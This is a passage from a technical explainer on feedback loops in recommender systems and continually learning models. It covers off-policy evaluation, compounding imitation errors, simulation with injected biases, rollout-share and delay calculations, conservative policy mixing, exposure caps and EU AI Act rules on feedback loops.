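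V is a policy's expected total reward, with later steps discounted by γ. Q^π(s,a) is the expected total reward from taking action a in state s and then following the old policy. The inner sum is the new policy's *advantage* in state s, which is the gain from using the new policy for one choice there and the old policy for all later choices.

The formula weights these advantages by d^{π′}(s), the share of time the new policy will spend in each state, but the logs contain the old policy's states. We can see why the new policy's states are the right ones by letting the new policy control the first few steps and then hand over to the old one. Delaying the handover by one step changes the expected reward by the new policy's advantage in the state it has reached by then.

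Suppose a new feed does slightly better with engaged users and much worse with bored ones, and also bores more people:

| State | New policy's advantage | Share of time, old policy | Share of time, new policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engaged | +0.02 | 98% | 80% |
| Bored | −0.30 | 2% | 20% |

The average advantage is +0.014 when weighted by the old policy's states, but −0.044 when weighted by the new policy's states. With γ = 0.9, the first average implies a gain of 0.14 in total reward, but the new feed would actually lose 0.44. The estimate can therefore have the wrong sign even if every advantage in the table is correct.

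The lemma also assumes that deployment does not change the environment. If creators respond to the new feed by making more videos in category A, the full comparison needs another term for how the old policy would have performed with the new supply of videos. Logs from before the launch contain no direct evidence about this term.

### How small errors compound

Researchers have calculated how bad the mismatch can get in imitation learning, where a policy learns to copy an expert from recordings. Suppose the policy makes a mistake with probability ε per step in the states that the expert visits. If mistakes didn't affect later steps, the policy would make about εT of them in T steps. In the worst case, though, one mistake makes every later step wrong too, as when the racing-game car strays onto the verge. A mistake at step t then spoils about T − t further steps, so the expected total over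 the run is roughly εT²/2.

*Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) proves that if a learned policy errs with probability ε on the states the expert visits, and each step costs at most 1, its total cost over T steps exceeds the expert's by at most εT². Some problems do show quadratic growth, so no general bound can grow more slowly.

An offline test on the expert's states gives the same score to two policies that each make mistakes at a rate of 0.1 percent per step, even if one recovers immediately and the other never does. Over 100 steps, the policy that never recovers spends an average of 4.9 steps in error, compared with 0.1 for the other. Doubling the length to 200 steps nearly quadruples the first figure, to 18.8, but only doubles the second, to 0.2.

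The remedy in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* is an algorithm called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation. It first trains a policy on the expert's recordings. It then runs that policy, asks the expert what to do in the states the policy reached, adds the answers to the data and trains again on everything collected so far. After many repetitions it keeps the version that does best in validation. If a policy's error rate is ε in the states it visits itself, its extra cost is at most

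$$u\,T\,\varepsilon$$

where u is the most that a single wrong action can add to the expert's later costs. When the expert can get back on track within a few steps, u is small and the cost grows in proportion to T. When one mistake ruins the rest of the run, u can be as large as T, and the bound is quadratic again. Training on the right states doesn't make an unforgiving environment forgiving.

More recent work shows that errors can grow more slowly or more quickly than the square of T. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) points out that quadratic growth is the worst case when actions are discrete, and that a different training loss can sometimes remove the dependence on T. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that with continuous actions, such as steering angles, errors can grow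 exponentially with the horizon even when the system being controlled is stable.

DAgger cannot be applied directly to recommenders because they have no expert who can identify the right video for each state. Its two quantities are still worth measuring: the error rate in states the policy itself creates, and how long the system takes to recover after a bad choice.

### Similar loss, different behaviour

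The compounding-error bounds concern worst cases. In *Butterfly Effects of SGD Noise*, Block, Foster and colleagues (2023) found a large gap between offline and closed-loop results in an experiment they had made as easy as possible. They trained neural networks to copy an expert that controlled simulated robots, mostly a two-legged walker. The networks were large enough to represent the expert exactly and trained on 900 demonstrations of 1,000 steps each. Both the expert and the simulated physics were deterministic.

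The offline loss, which measures how far the network's actions are from the expert's, fell smoothly during training. But when each version of the network controlled the walker for 1,000 steps, the reward varied widely between versions. Between nearby training steps, the reward could change by more than 50 percent of its maximum while the offline loss changed by less than 1 percent of its range.

Block and colleagues ran 278 variations of the experiment and traced the swings to the way networks learn. Each update uses a small random batch of examples, which nudges the weights in a random direction. The nudge barely affects any single action, but the walker's movements feed its effect back into the network a thousand times. Fresh demonstrations at every training step, larger networks and standard regularisation didn't stop the swings. Bigger batches and a faster reduction of the step size helped,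 but they slowed training.

The best remedy was an *exponential moving average* of the weights. The engineer keeps a second copy of the network and, after each update, moves it a small fraction of the way towards the current weights. During the middle half of training, this cut the range of rewards from 0.56 to 0.10 of the expert's average for a Transformer, and from 0.19 to 0.03 for a simpler network. However, averaging did not make up for a shortage of data. With 100 demonstrations, it raised the simpler network's final reward only from 0.80 to 0.83.

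In most of the full-data runs, the swings had died down by the end of training, when the updates became very small. A product that retrains on live data every few hours may never reach that stage. Two of the five robots showed only mild swings. The effect also appeared in language models. Given the same opening, versions of a small story-writing model a few updates apart wrote two characters either fighting over a ball or sharing it.

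In a launch test, one good run of one version is weak evidence. A team should run several neighbouring versions in a closed loop and look at the worst result as well as the average. Averaging the versions' weights reduces the random error that enters the loop, but it doesn't lower the loop gain.

### Reweighting old sessions

*Off-policy evaluation* tries to correct for the mismatch without running the new policy. It estimates how much reward a policy would earn from data that another policy collected. The standard method is *importance weighting*, which counts a recorded session more if the new policy would have been more likely to produce it. Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, give the weight for a session of H steps:

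$$\prod_{t=0}^{H-1} \frac{\pi'(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi(a_t\mid s_t)}$$

The average of each session's reward multiplied by its weight is a correct estimate, in expectation, of the new policy's average reward, provided the old policy had some chance of taking every action the new one might take. A feed that always shows its top-ranked video fails this requirement, which is one reason engineers add a little randomness to live systems.

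The trouble is that the ratios multiply. Suppose the old feed shows A half of the time and the new one 60 percent of the time. Each A then has a ratio of 1.2, and a session of 50 As has a weight of 1.2⁵⁰, or about 9,100. Such a session will practically never occur, but the weights of ordinary sessions also spread out as sessions get longer. A rule of thumb divides the number of sessions by the average squared weight to find how many equally weighted sessions the data are worth. For a million sessions of 50 videos:

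| Share of A under the new policy | Average squared weight | Equivalent number of sessions |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 7.1 | 141,000 |
| 70% | 1,700 | 600 |
| 80% | 4.8 million | Less than 1 |

The method can handle a small change to the policy, but with a large change or a long horizon, the estimate depends on a few sessions with very large weights. Researchers call this the *curse of horizon*.

The estimate's error margin may not reveal the problem. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) works through an example in which the variance of the weights rises from 2.8 at 4 steps to 5.8 billion at 64. Measuring it from 100,000 simulated episodes gave a lower variance at 64 steps than at 32, although the true variance is higher at 64. The episodes with huge weights were so rare that none appeared in the sample. An analyst could easily mistake the low measured variance for a sign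 that the estimate is precise.

### Weighting states instead

Jiang and Xie describe a case in which the curse is clearly avoidable. There is only one state, and the old policy picks one of two actions at random at every step. A modest log would be enough to estimate the value of each action, and hence of any policy. Yet if the new policy always picks the first action, importance weighting uses only the sessions in which the old policy also picked it at every step, which is about one in 10¹⁵ for 50-step sessions.

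The alternative is to weight each recorded state and action separately, by how much more often the new policy would visit that pair:

$$w(s,a) = \frac{d^{\pi'}(s,a)}{d^{\pi}(s,a)}$$

The new policy's reward per step is then the average of w(s,a) times the recorded reward. In the one-state example, no weight exceeds 2, however long the sessions are. To evaluate the leaning policy from the even policy's logs in the first toy feed, an analyst would use weights of about 2.4, 0.3, 0.4 and 1.0 for the four state-action pairs. *Off-Policy Evaluation Under Nonignorable Missing Data* (2025) says this kind of weight plays a critical role in breaking the curse of horizon.

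In return, the method needs the stronger assumption that the recorded state contains everything in the past that affects the future. Whole-session weights don't require this, because they use the state only to look up the probabilities of actions. A user's state in a log usually consists of recent views and a profile. If it omits boredom, two users with the same record can respond very differently to the next video. *Exponential Hardness of Off-Policy Evaluation under History-Dependent Logging* (2026) finds that evaluation can be exponentially hard when the true state is hidden and the logging policy uses the history, as a recommender does.

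The logs must also cover the states that the new policy will visit. *Adaptive Probe Design for Auditing AI Agents* (2026) points out that if the new policy reaches a state-action pair missing from the logs, no reweighting can recover that pair's contribution without further assumptions. Self-reinforcing loops tend to lead to such pairs. For example, if no earlier feed produced users who watched almost nothing but category A for three months, the logs will contain no such users.

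Finally, someone has to estimate either the weights or the value of each state. Jiang and Xie show that a popular method for estimating values can diverge even with unlimited data and a model that can represent the right answer. A more flexible model can make the problem worse, whereas in ordinary prediction it at least lowers the best achievable error.

A more basic problem is that reweighting recorded sessions can't show how a loop through shared state would have developed under another policy. A platform may have a billion sessions, but it has only one history of its popularity counts, creators and successive models, which all the sessions share. This sharing also distorts live tests. To study such loops before launch, a team has to generate other histories itself.

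### Injecting a small bias

The procedure compares two simulated histories that differ only in a small push:

1. Build a model of how users respond to what they see, including how their tastes change with exposure and how fast the changes fade. Fit what you can from logs and past experiments.
2. Connect it to the real ranking code and training pipeline, with the same filters, delays and retraining schedule as in production.
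3. Run many retraining rounds and save the result as the baseline.
4. Repeat the run with the same random draws, but add a small bias at the start, such as 1 percent more recorded clicks for category A.
5. After each round, measure the difference between the two runs. Its growth from one round to the next is an estimate of the loop gain.
6. Repeat everything with other random draws, other biases and other assumptions about users' sensitivity.

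Barlacchi and colleagues ran their simulations in an open-source framework that can serve as a template for the first three steps. Operators can adjust its retraining interval and adoption rate. When simulated users choose for themselves, a "temperature" setting controls how consistently they pick the option with the highest utility. The framework's choice model doesn't include a rule, as such, for how exposure changes taste, so an operator would add one.

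The toy feed with an appeal gap shows what the output looks like. In that model, a round that showed only A added 0.4 to the gap. On a real platform nobody would know this number, so suppose the plausible range is from 0.05 to 0.4. Inject a gap of 0.01 into a feed that is otherwise evenly balanced:

| Added by a round of only A | Gain, steep ranking | Gap after 10 rounds, steep | Gain, flat ranking | Gap after 10 rounds, flat |
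|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.006 | 0.91 | 0.004 |
| 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.010 | 0.92 | 0.004 |
| 0.20 | 1.10 | 0.026 | 0.94 | 0.005 |
| 0.40 | 1.30 | 0.138 | 0.98 | 0.008 |

The result is a range of gains for each design, from 0.95 to 1.30 for steep ranking and from 0.91 to 0.98 for flat ranking. These ranges are enough to compare the designs, though not to predict category A's share of the feed by June. Flat ranking damps the bias at every sensitivity considered and would reach a gain of 1 only at a sensitivity of 0.5. Steep ranking reaches a gain of 1 at a sensitivity of 0.1, so the case for launching it depends on evidence that taste is less sensitive to exposure than that.

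The measured gain is most useful in the middle rounds, where the difference changes by a steady factor. In earlier rounds, a system with several linked quantities can give a misleading gain, because the fastest-growing combination needs time to dominate the others. By very late rounds, the loop may have saturated. Ten rounds are too few for a slow loop, since at a gain of 1.05 a bias takes 47 rounds to grow tenfold.

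The test result also depends on how large the added bias is and where it is added. Some loops start only above a threshold, for example when an item has to enter the top five before anyone sees it, so a small bias may die out where a larger one would grow. Biasing the users' tastes tests a different path from biasing the click log or the popularity counts. If a bias towards A grows and an equal bias towards B fades, something in the pipeline already favours A.

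Two controls help interpret the results. In one, the feed ignores what users do. If the bias still grows, the simulated users are amplifying it on their own, much as consumption became less diverse in Barlacchi and colleagues' simulations even when nobody followed the recommender. The other compares two runs with no added bias but different random draws, to measure how far apart they drift by chance. Each simulated user should have a separate stream of random numbers. Otherwise, one extra click can shift the draws for everyone who comes later, and runs will diverge for reasons unrelated to the loop.

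### How a simulator can mislead

A simulator can only amplify a bias through paths that its builders included. Jiang and colleagues assume in their simulations that exposure strengthens taste, as do Kalimeris and colleagues, so neither set of simulations can show whether it does. A simulator's predictions also depend on its model of user behaviour. Barlacchi and colleagues cite earlier work in which replacing one standard model of consumer choice with another significantly changed the predicted diversity.

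Fitting the simulated users to real data does not fully solve this. According to *Autonomous Information Seeking* (2026), a survey of recommenders built on AI agents, most user simulators build their profiles from real interaction data. Those data came from the old policy. Someone who watched a lot of football because the feed kept showing it will enter the simulator as a football fan, and the test will treat an effect of the loop as a taste the person already had.

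Simulators also contain information that the live system won't have, such as each user's true interests, and engineers may be tempted to train on it. In *To Distill or Decide?*, Song, Rohatgi and colleagues (2025) trained simulated robots that saw only images to copy an expert that could see the full state. As random noise in the motors increased, this approach became less competitive with ordinary reinforcement learning from images. In a launch test, the policy should receive only the inputs it will get in production.

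Many teams now use language models as simulated users, but *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* (2025) notes that direct comparisons with real people in interactive settings are scarce. In one of the largest, *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026), 451 people played customers in 165 airline and shop tasks, dealing with the same AI agent as 31 simulators. An index from 0 to 100 compared the simulators with people on how they behaved, how often the agent succeeded and how they rated it. The best simulator scored 76.0, while separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another.

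The simulated customers were too cooperative. They gave all their details at once, seldom sounded unsure and tended to change course quietly when the agent made a mistake, whereas real people pushed back. This made the agent's job easier and inflated its success rate. The simulated customers also gave overly generous ratings. The models in the study are no longer the newest, but more capable models were not reliably better at standing in for people, and four models trained to imitate users or sound human all scored below 68.

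The simulated users' lack of irritation is a serious problem for a loop test. Real people can damp a loop by getting bored, complaining or leaving, so a test with patient simulated users may overestimate the loop's gain. It may also hide the harm, because simulated users stay with a feed that would have driven real people away. The study covers single conversations, so it doesn't show which error would be larger over months.

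Bougie and colleagues report more encouraging evidence from ContextSim, a simulator that gives each artificial user a daily schedule, a location and a reason for opening the app. They replayed 55 past A/B tests from a food recommendation platform, using only information from before each test, and compared the simulated and real numbers of pages visited. ContextSim matched the real results more closely than the earlier simulators they tried. Live results with settings chosen using ContextSim also favour it, although that comparison has no error margins.

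These checks concern which design people engage with more, so they don't test whether simulated users' tastes change with exposure as real users' tastes do. The loop gain depends on that change. Bougie and colleagues also report that the language model sometimes invents facts about rare, new or popular items, which are often the items whose exposure a loop test follows. They add that the simulated contexts may miss abrupt shifts in preference.

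A better check is to replay a past change in exposure in the simulator and compare how long its effect lasts with what happened in reality. The bedtime campaign that Luo and colleagues studied would suit a simulator of that platform, because its effect on late-night use had mostly faded after eight weeks. If the simulated effect lasted much longer, tastes in the simulator would probably be fading too slowly, or the retrained model would be reinforcing them too much, and the estimated gains would be too high.

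## Limiting the rollout

Simulation put the gain of steep ranking between 0.95 and 1.30, which is too wide a range for deciding whether to launch. An operator who launches anyway will usually begin with a small *rollout share*, the fraction of traffic that the new policy serves. This limits how many people a bad policy can reach. It may also weaken the loop, depending on where the loop runs.

### What a small share bounds

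Suppose first that the appeal gap lies in shared state, for instance because creators make more of category A when A gets more views. All traffic then moves one common gap. Steep ranking serves a share s of the traffic, and flat ranking, the old policy, serves the rest. While the gap is small, 0.9 of the gain comes from the part of the gap that survives each round. Flat ranking would add 0.08 if it served everyone, and steep ranking would add 0.4:

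$$g(s) = 0.9 + 0.08\,(1-s) + 0.4\,s = 0.98 + 0.32\,s$$

The gain is 0.996 at a 5 percent rollout, passes 1 at 6.25 percent, and reaches 1.012 at 10 percent and 1.3 at full rollout. In a year-long 5 percent trial with weekly rounds, an initial deviation would shrink by about a fifth, but with the same policy at full rollout it would keep growing.

Now suppose the gap lies in each user's own tastes. A treated user sees only the steep feed at any rollout share, so the gain for that user is 1.3 and the user's gap grows about eightfold over eight weeks.

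Two kinds of limit do affect a loop that runs through user state. One limits how long each user is treated. If the operator swaps the treated group every two weeks, no user's gap grows by more than a factor of 1.7 during treatment. However, more people pass through the trial, and slow effects do not have time to appear. The other mixes the policies within a session, using a random draw to decide which policy picks each video.

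| Design | Gain in shared state | Gain in a treated user's state |
|---|---|---|
| 5% of users, steep ranking for every video | 0.996 | 1.3 |
| 5% of users, steep ranking for half of their videos | 0.988 | 1.14 |
| All users, steep ranking for 5% of videos | 0.996 | 0.996 |

The last design is the gentlest on each person, but everyone gets some of both policies, so no untreated group remains for comparison.

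### When part of the data does not respond

For models that an operator retrains on their own effects, there is a theorem behind the first calculation. Lee and Zrnic (2026), in *Partially Performative Prediction*, let a fixed fraction f of the data come from a source that the deployed model doesn't affect. If the model changes by δ, only the other part of the data moves, so the whole mixture shifts by at most (1 − f)εδ instead of εδ. The rest of the argument for ordinary retraining goes through unchanged, and the bound on the loop gain becomes

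$$(1-f)\,\frac{\varepsilon\beta}{\gamma}$$

with ε for sensitivity, β for smoothness and γ for curvature, as before. If an unchanging old policy serves the traffic outside the trial, f is 1 − s and the bound shrinks in proportion to the rollout share. For example, if εβ/γ is 4 at full rollout, the theorem guarantees that retraining settles at any share below 25 percent. Above that, the guarantee lapses.

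The toy gain falls much less than this. At a 5 percent share it is 0.996, far above a twentieth of 1.3. Lee and Zrnic's environment responds only to the current model, whereas more than 90 percent of the toy gap carries over whatever is deployed. Only the 0.4s term shrinks in proportion to the share. When tastes and habits fade slowly, a small share therefore leaves the gain closer to 1 than an operator might expect from the theorem.

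The unresponsive part of the data also has to stay the same from one round of retraining to the next. Lee and Zrnic used data on 30,000 people to simulate loan applicants who adjust their records to improve a credit score. Mixing in a fixed group who didn't adjust their records reduced the total excess loss from retraining. When the simulation redrew that group's characteristics at random every round, a larger group increased the loss. On many platforms, the old policy keeps retraining on a log it shares with the new policy, so its traffic also responds to the new policy, and f is smaller than 1 − s.

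The formula for g(s) has assumptions of its own, and it's fairly easy to break them by accident:

- The share must count traffic. If 5 percent of users get the new feed and they watch three times as much as everyone else, they supply about 14 percent of the views, and the gain is 1.02.
- Everyone must draw on the same pool. If a platform launches in one small country with its own popularity chart, the new policy may serve 1 percent of world traffic but all of that chart's traffic, and the local gain is 1.3. This can be a good way to see the loop at full strength in a small population, provided that the operator meant to do it.
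- The response must have no threshold. If a video needs a certain count to reach a trending page, a small trial may never push anything over the line.

### The delay budget

A deviation goes on growing until somebody withdraws the policy. If detection and withdrawal take D rounds, the growth in that time is

$$g^D$$

At a gain of 1.3 and D = 6, this is about 4.8. D has to include the time it takes for the change to show in the data, for a person to look and decide, and to restore the old policy on every server. An automatic stop removes the wait for a person, which is often the longest part.

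A team can also start from the largest deviation it will accept and calculate how many rounds it has to respond. To keep a deviation from doubling, it has two full rounds at a gain of 1.3 and 14 at a gain of 1.05. Fourteen rounds is comfortable if each lasts a week, but for Composer, with a new version every five hours, it is just under three days. The best way to measure D is probably a drill in which someone plants a harmless change and times how long the rest of the team takes to notice and remove it.

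### How large each step should be

Rollout share and delay work together, since the share sets the gain and the delay sets how often it compounds. In the toy model, with the gap in shared state:

| Rollout share | Gain | Growth in 2 rounds | Growth in 6 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.996 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| 10% | 1.012 | 1.02 | 1.07 |
| 25% | 1.06 | 1.12 | 1.42 |
| 50% | 1.14 | 1.30 | 2.19 |
| 100% | 1.3 | 1.69 | 4.83 |

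If a schedule doubles the share at each step, the move from 50 to 100 percent adds 0.16 to the gain, ten times as much as the move from 5 to 10 percent. Small early steps make sense because they protect people from ordinary faults, but the danger from a loop in shared state is greatest at the last step.

To choose a step, let M be the most growth the operator will accept before withdrawal, g₀ the gain under the old policy, and g₁ the highest plausible gain at full rollout. Setting g(s)^D equal to M and solving for s gives

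$$s \le \frac{M^{1/D} - g_0}{g_1 - g_0}$$

The rollout can take larger steps when withdrawal is faster. With g₀ = 0.98, g₁ = 1.3 and a tolerance of M = 1.5, the next step can go to 28 percent if D is 6 rounds, and to 76 percent if D is 2.

The first value of g₁ has to come from simulation, here the top of the range. Later steps can revise it. Since the formula for g(s) is a straight line, the gain measured at share s implies

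$$g_1 = g_0 + \frac{g(s) - g_0}{s}$$

At a 5 percent share, a gain of 0.996, compared with 0.98 under the old policy, gives g₁ = 0.98 + 0.016/0.05 = 1.3. The clean trial could therefore have been used to predict the problem. But dividing by s multiplies any measurement error by 20, so an error of 0.01 in g(s) moves the forecast to 1.1 or 1.5. At a share of 25 percent, the factor is only 4. An operator who can't yet measure the gain well should keep the pessimistic value of g₁ and work on reducing D.

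### Limiting the size of a policy change

Mixing policies action by action has a theory, and it is older than most deployed reinforcement learning. Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, consider an operator with a current policy π and a candidate π′ that looks better on average. Instead of switching, the operator deploys

$$\pi_{\text{new}}(a\mid s) = (1-\alpha)\,\pi(a\mid s) + \alpha\,\pi'(a\mid s)$$

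so that each action comes from the candidate with probability α. They prove that

$$V(\pi_{\text{new}}) - V(\pi) \;\ge\; \frac{\alpha}{1-\gamma}\left(\mathbb{A} - \frac{2\alpha\gamma\varepsilon}{1-\gamma(1-\alpha)}\right)$$

Here 𝔸 is the candidate's advantage averaged over the states that the *old* policy visits, so the operator can estimate it from old logs. γ is again the discount factor, and ε is now the candidate's largest average advantage or disadvantage in any single state. The first term in the brackets is the benefit the operator would get if the states stayed the same, and the second is a penalty because they will change.

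The proof bounds the loss at each step of a session. With probability (1 − α)^t, no action before step t came from the candidate. The session's state then has the same distribution as under the old policy, so the candidate's expected advantage is 𝔸. Otherwise the session may be in any state, and the advantage can fall short of 𝔸 by at most 2ε. Since the operator uses the candidate with probability α at step t, the loss at that step is at most 2αε(1 − (1 − α)^t). Summing these bounds over all steps with weights γ^t gives the penalty.

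For small steps α, the benefit grows in proportion to α and the penalty in proportion to α², so if 𝔸 is positive, the benefit exceeds the penalty when the step is small enough.

How small can be sobering. Take the feed that does slightly better with engaged users (+0.02) and much worse with bored ones (−0.30), where the old policy's users are bored 2 percent of the time. Then 𝔸 is 0.0136, ε is 0.30, and with γ = 0.9 the bound guarantees an improvement only if

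$$\alpha < \frac{(1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{A}}{\gamma\,(2\varepsilon - \mathbb{A})} \approx 0.26\%$$

With the same advantages and γ = 0.99, the limit drops to 0.02 percent. If the operator switches completely, the bound allows a loss of 5.3, while the actual loss in that example was 0.44. Kakade and Langford state that the bound is exact at every α for some two-state problem, so nobody can tighten it without knowing more about the system. For any γ of at least one half, the bound can't guarantee that a full switch is safe, because 𝔸 can't exceed ε.

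A trial on 0.1 percent of users has a different effect from a mixture at α = 0.1 percent. Treated users in the trial see only the new feed and lose an average of 0.44 each. In the mixture, users mostly stay in the states where the new feed does well, and the bound guarantees a small improvement for the average user.

When an operator knows only the largest possible reward R, Kakade and Langford recommend α = (1 − γ)𝔸/4R, with all values scaled to lie between 0 and R. Their full algorithm also accounts for error in estimating 𝔸. The operator chooses a tolerance and collects enough data to estimate 𝔸 to within a third of that tolerance. If the estimate is below two-thirds of the tolerance, the operator stops. Otherwise, the operator subtracts a third of the tolerance from the estimate and uses the result to compute the step. The algorithm stops after at most 72R²/tolerance² updates. With R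 = 1 and a tolerance of 0.01, that is 720,000 updates, or about 400 years at Composer's pace. Nobody would follow this schedule literally, but operators can subtract the error margin before choosing the step in any rollout.

In their analysis, the guarantee depends on an average error over states, whereas the usual guarantee for a full switch depends on the worst error in any state. *Monotone and Conservative Policy Iteration Beyond the Tabular Case* (2025) analyses the same kind of mixture with approximate values, and its guarantee includes the approximation error as a separate term. Both analyses take the environment as fixed, so they cover how a policy moves users between states but not how creators respond to the feed. To account for creators' responses, the operator needs the calculation with s.

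### Floors, caps and counters

The remaining limits change what the policy may do while it runs. In the toy feed they affect quite different parts of the loop.

An *exploration floor* reserves a fraction e of the feed for videos drawn evenly from A and B. It lowers the gain of steep ranking to 1.3 − 0.4e. A floor of 10 percent lowers the gain to 1.26, and lowering it to 1 would take a floor of 75 percent. The 10 percent floor does keep A from exceeding 95 percent of the feed, and it continues to provide data on both kinds of video. Kakade and Langford describe a policy-gradient learner with two states, i and j, that improves its choices at i by staying there more often. Its visits to j fall from 20 percent of the time to as little as one in ten million, so it gets almost no data about j, and its reward stays nearly flat for a long time. With a floor of 2 percent, split evenly between leaving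 and staying, the learner would still spend about 1 percent of its time in j.

Giving every action a minimum probability works less well when a neglected state is many steps away. In another of their examples, a chain of 50 states, two of the three actions lead back and one leads forward, and a policy that chooses evenly among them needs about 10¹⁵ steps to reach the end. Their remedy is to start the learner in chosen states, but an operator can't choose the state a person starts in. Reserving some whole sessions for a different policy comes closer to that remedy than scattering random videos through every session.

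An *exposure cap* sets the maximum share of the feed that A may fill. With a cap of 60 percent, the loop starts with the full gain of 1.3, but exposure stops rising after about six rounds. Tastes keep shifting until fading balances the extra exposure at a gap of 0.8. If the operator then removed the cap, steep ranking would raise A's share to 83 percent at once. The cap also applies equally to people who wanted a lot of A before the loop began. However, it works at any rollout share and inside a single user's state.

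A *decayed exposure counter* acts earlier. Let the counter c keep a fraction r of its value each round and add A's share of the feed minus B's. The ranking then uses d − kc in place of the gap d, where k is the strength of the damping. For small gaps, steep ranking gives

$$d' = 1.3\,d - 0.4\,k\,c, \qquad c' = d + (r-k)\,c$$

The loop dies out for any k between 0.3 and 2.3 when r = 0.9, but only for k between 1.5 and 1.8 when r = 0.5. If k is below the range, the counter decays too quickly to hold A back, and if k is above it, the feed overcorrects and swings between A and B by a growing margin. A counter that decays slowly is much easier to tune, though it will also hold back a real interest of the user's.

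Meta runs such a counter on Instagram, in the system that *CLEAR* describes. It matches each delivered video to an interest and counts ordinary recommendations as well as promoted ones. If it counted only its own promotions, it could keep promoting a topic that already filled the feed. In a six-day randomised test, Meta moved from daily to real-time counting and recalibrated the damping, and its "flooding days" metric fell by 15.4 percent. Because the test made both changes together, faster counting may account for only part of the improvement.

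It is also hard to judge from Meta's figures whether users like the result. Users liked 11.55 percent of the recommendations that matched an interest they had declared, against 9.90 percent of other recommendations. But they skipped the matching ones slightly more often in the first three seconds and spent 10 percent less time on each. These figures compare kinds of video, without random assignment.

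Users can also set limits. When someone suppresses an interest, Meta stores that choice separately from the model's inferences, so later inferences can't undo it. Compared with the existing filter alone, also demoting similar videos made suppressed interests 11.8 percent less likely to reappear on the same day and 24 percent less likely after 28 days.

### Slower retraining and frozen weights

Retraining less often gives people more time per round. Suppose that the toy feed's ranking follows the gap only as it stood at the last retraining. With retraining every n weeks, a small gap grows between one retraining and the next by a factor of

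$$4 - 3 \times 0.9^{\,n}$$

For n = 1 the factor is 1.3, as before. For n = 6 it is 2.4, whereas six weekly rounds would multiply the gap by 4.8. However, the factor is above 1 for every n. Repeating the calculation with other values of β gives a threshold of β = 0.5 for every n, so slower retraining changes how fast this loop grows but not whether it grows. Slower retraining also makes the growth harder to see for a while, because A's share of the feed stays flat between retrainings while tastes continue to shift, and then jumps at the next retraining.

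Lee and Zrnic compare two deployment schedules. A *greedy* learner deploys after every data point, and a *lazy* one collects a growing batch between deployments. In an environment without outside drift, their bound on the greedy learner's total excess loss grows with the square root of the number of deployments, while their bound for the lazy learner stays constant if its batches grow fast enough. The lazy learner has an advantage in this comparison because it uses far more data per deployment, and Lee and Zrnic don't know whether greedy learning is worse or only harder to analyse.

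Frozen weights are the limiting case. If the operator retrains once at a gap of 0.05 and then stops, A keeps 52.5 percent of the feed permanently, and tastes drift only until the gap reaches 0.2. This assumes that the ranking uses no live data. A model with frozen weights that takes live popularity counts or users' recent history as input can still track the gap from week to week, and its gain stays at 1.3.

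| Limit on the steep feed | Gain at the start | A's share in the end | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.3 per week | Almost 100% | |
| 10% random videos | 1.26 per week | 95% | Some less relevant videos for everyone |
| Cap of 60% on A | 1.3 per week | 60% | People who want more A can't have it |
| Counter with r = 0.9, k = 1 | 0.9 per week | 50% | Holds back real interests too |
| Retraining every six weeks | 2.4 per six weeks | Almost 100% | Slower repairs, sudden jumps |
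| Frozen weights, no live inputs | No loop through the ranking | 52.5% | The model goes out of date |

### The case against freezing

Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026) argue in *Position* that deployed systems should keep learning when the world is too complex for the agent to master in advance and a reward signal remains available after launch. Under those conditions, they say, a fixed policy gets worse as the world changes until someone notices and retrains it, and a learner that keeps adapting would do better throughout. To the objection that engineers can test a fixed policy exhaustively, they reply that fixed policies either degrade unsafely or need human intervention, which has its own risks.

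Behdin and colleagues' strongest commercial example is Lyft, which in 2021 began matching riders and drivers with a policy that learns online. The policy brought in more than $30 million of extra revenue a year, and pickup times improved. Before the global launch, Lyft ran extensive switchback tests, in which it alternated between policies. Behdin and colleagues also simulate a pendulum whose joint gradually rusts, and find that a policy that keeps learning still works as friction builds up, while a fixed policy fails.

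These cases are good evidence about change that comes from outside the policy, like the rust, but weaker evidence about change that the policy causes. Behdin and colleagues list policy-caused change first among their four reasons to keep learning, and their example is a recommender that shifts its users' preferences. But a learner that quickly adapts to preferences it is shifting creates the same loop as the toy feed, and the faster it adapts, the less time anyone has to intervene. Lyft's matches do change where its drivers are, but drivers soon move again, so that effect probably fades within hours, while a user's taste can last for months.

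The argument also depends on the reward. Behdin and colleagues restrict it to signals that an operator can trust, which they say include acceptance and click-through rates. Both of Composer's failures came from a reward that looked trustworthy in much the same way. Their other main example, Cursor Tab, gets a new model every 1.5 to 2 hours. At that rate there are at least 84 cycles a week, and a gain of 1.05 per cycle would multiply a deviation by 60 or more.

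The two sides are closer in practice than the titles suggest. Behdin and colleagues accept that periodic retraining is a form of continual learning, and they want continuous monitoring and fallback policies that operators can activate. They would remove the person who decides when to update, but in a system with a possible loop, that person is part of the delay budget. It is reasonable to let a system learn continually where its effects fade fast and the reward is hard to game, and to require a human decision for updates to anything that reads slow-moving shared state.

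### What EU law will require

Article 15(4) of the EU's AI Act, available in full on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, covers feedback loops in high-risk systems that continue to learn after release. Developers must eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that "possibly biased outputs" affect the system's later inputs. They must also take "appropriate mitigation measures" against any feedback loops that occur. The provision doesn't specify these measures or set a threshold. It mentions backup and fail-safe plans, but only for robustness in general.

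None of this applies yet, because the Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed the rules for high-risk systems. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and from 2 August 2028 to AI inside products that other EU safety law already regulates. The National Law Review gives employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure as examples of Annex III uses. A lender whose model learns from the defaults it helps to cause would be covered, but an ordinary video feed fits none of these examples.

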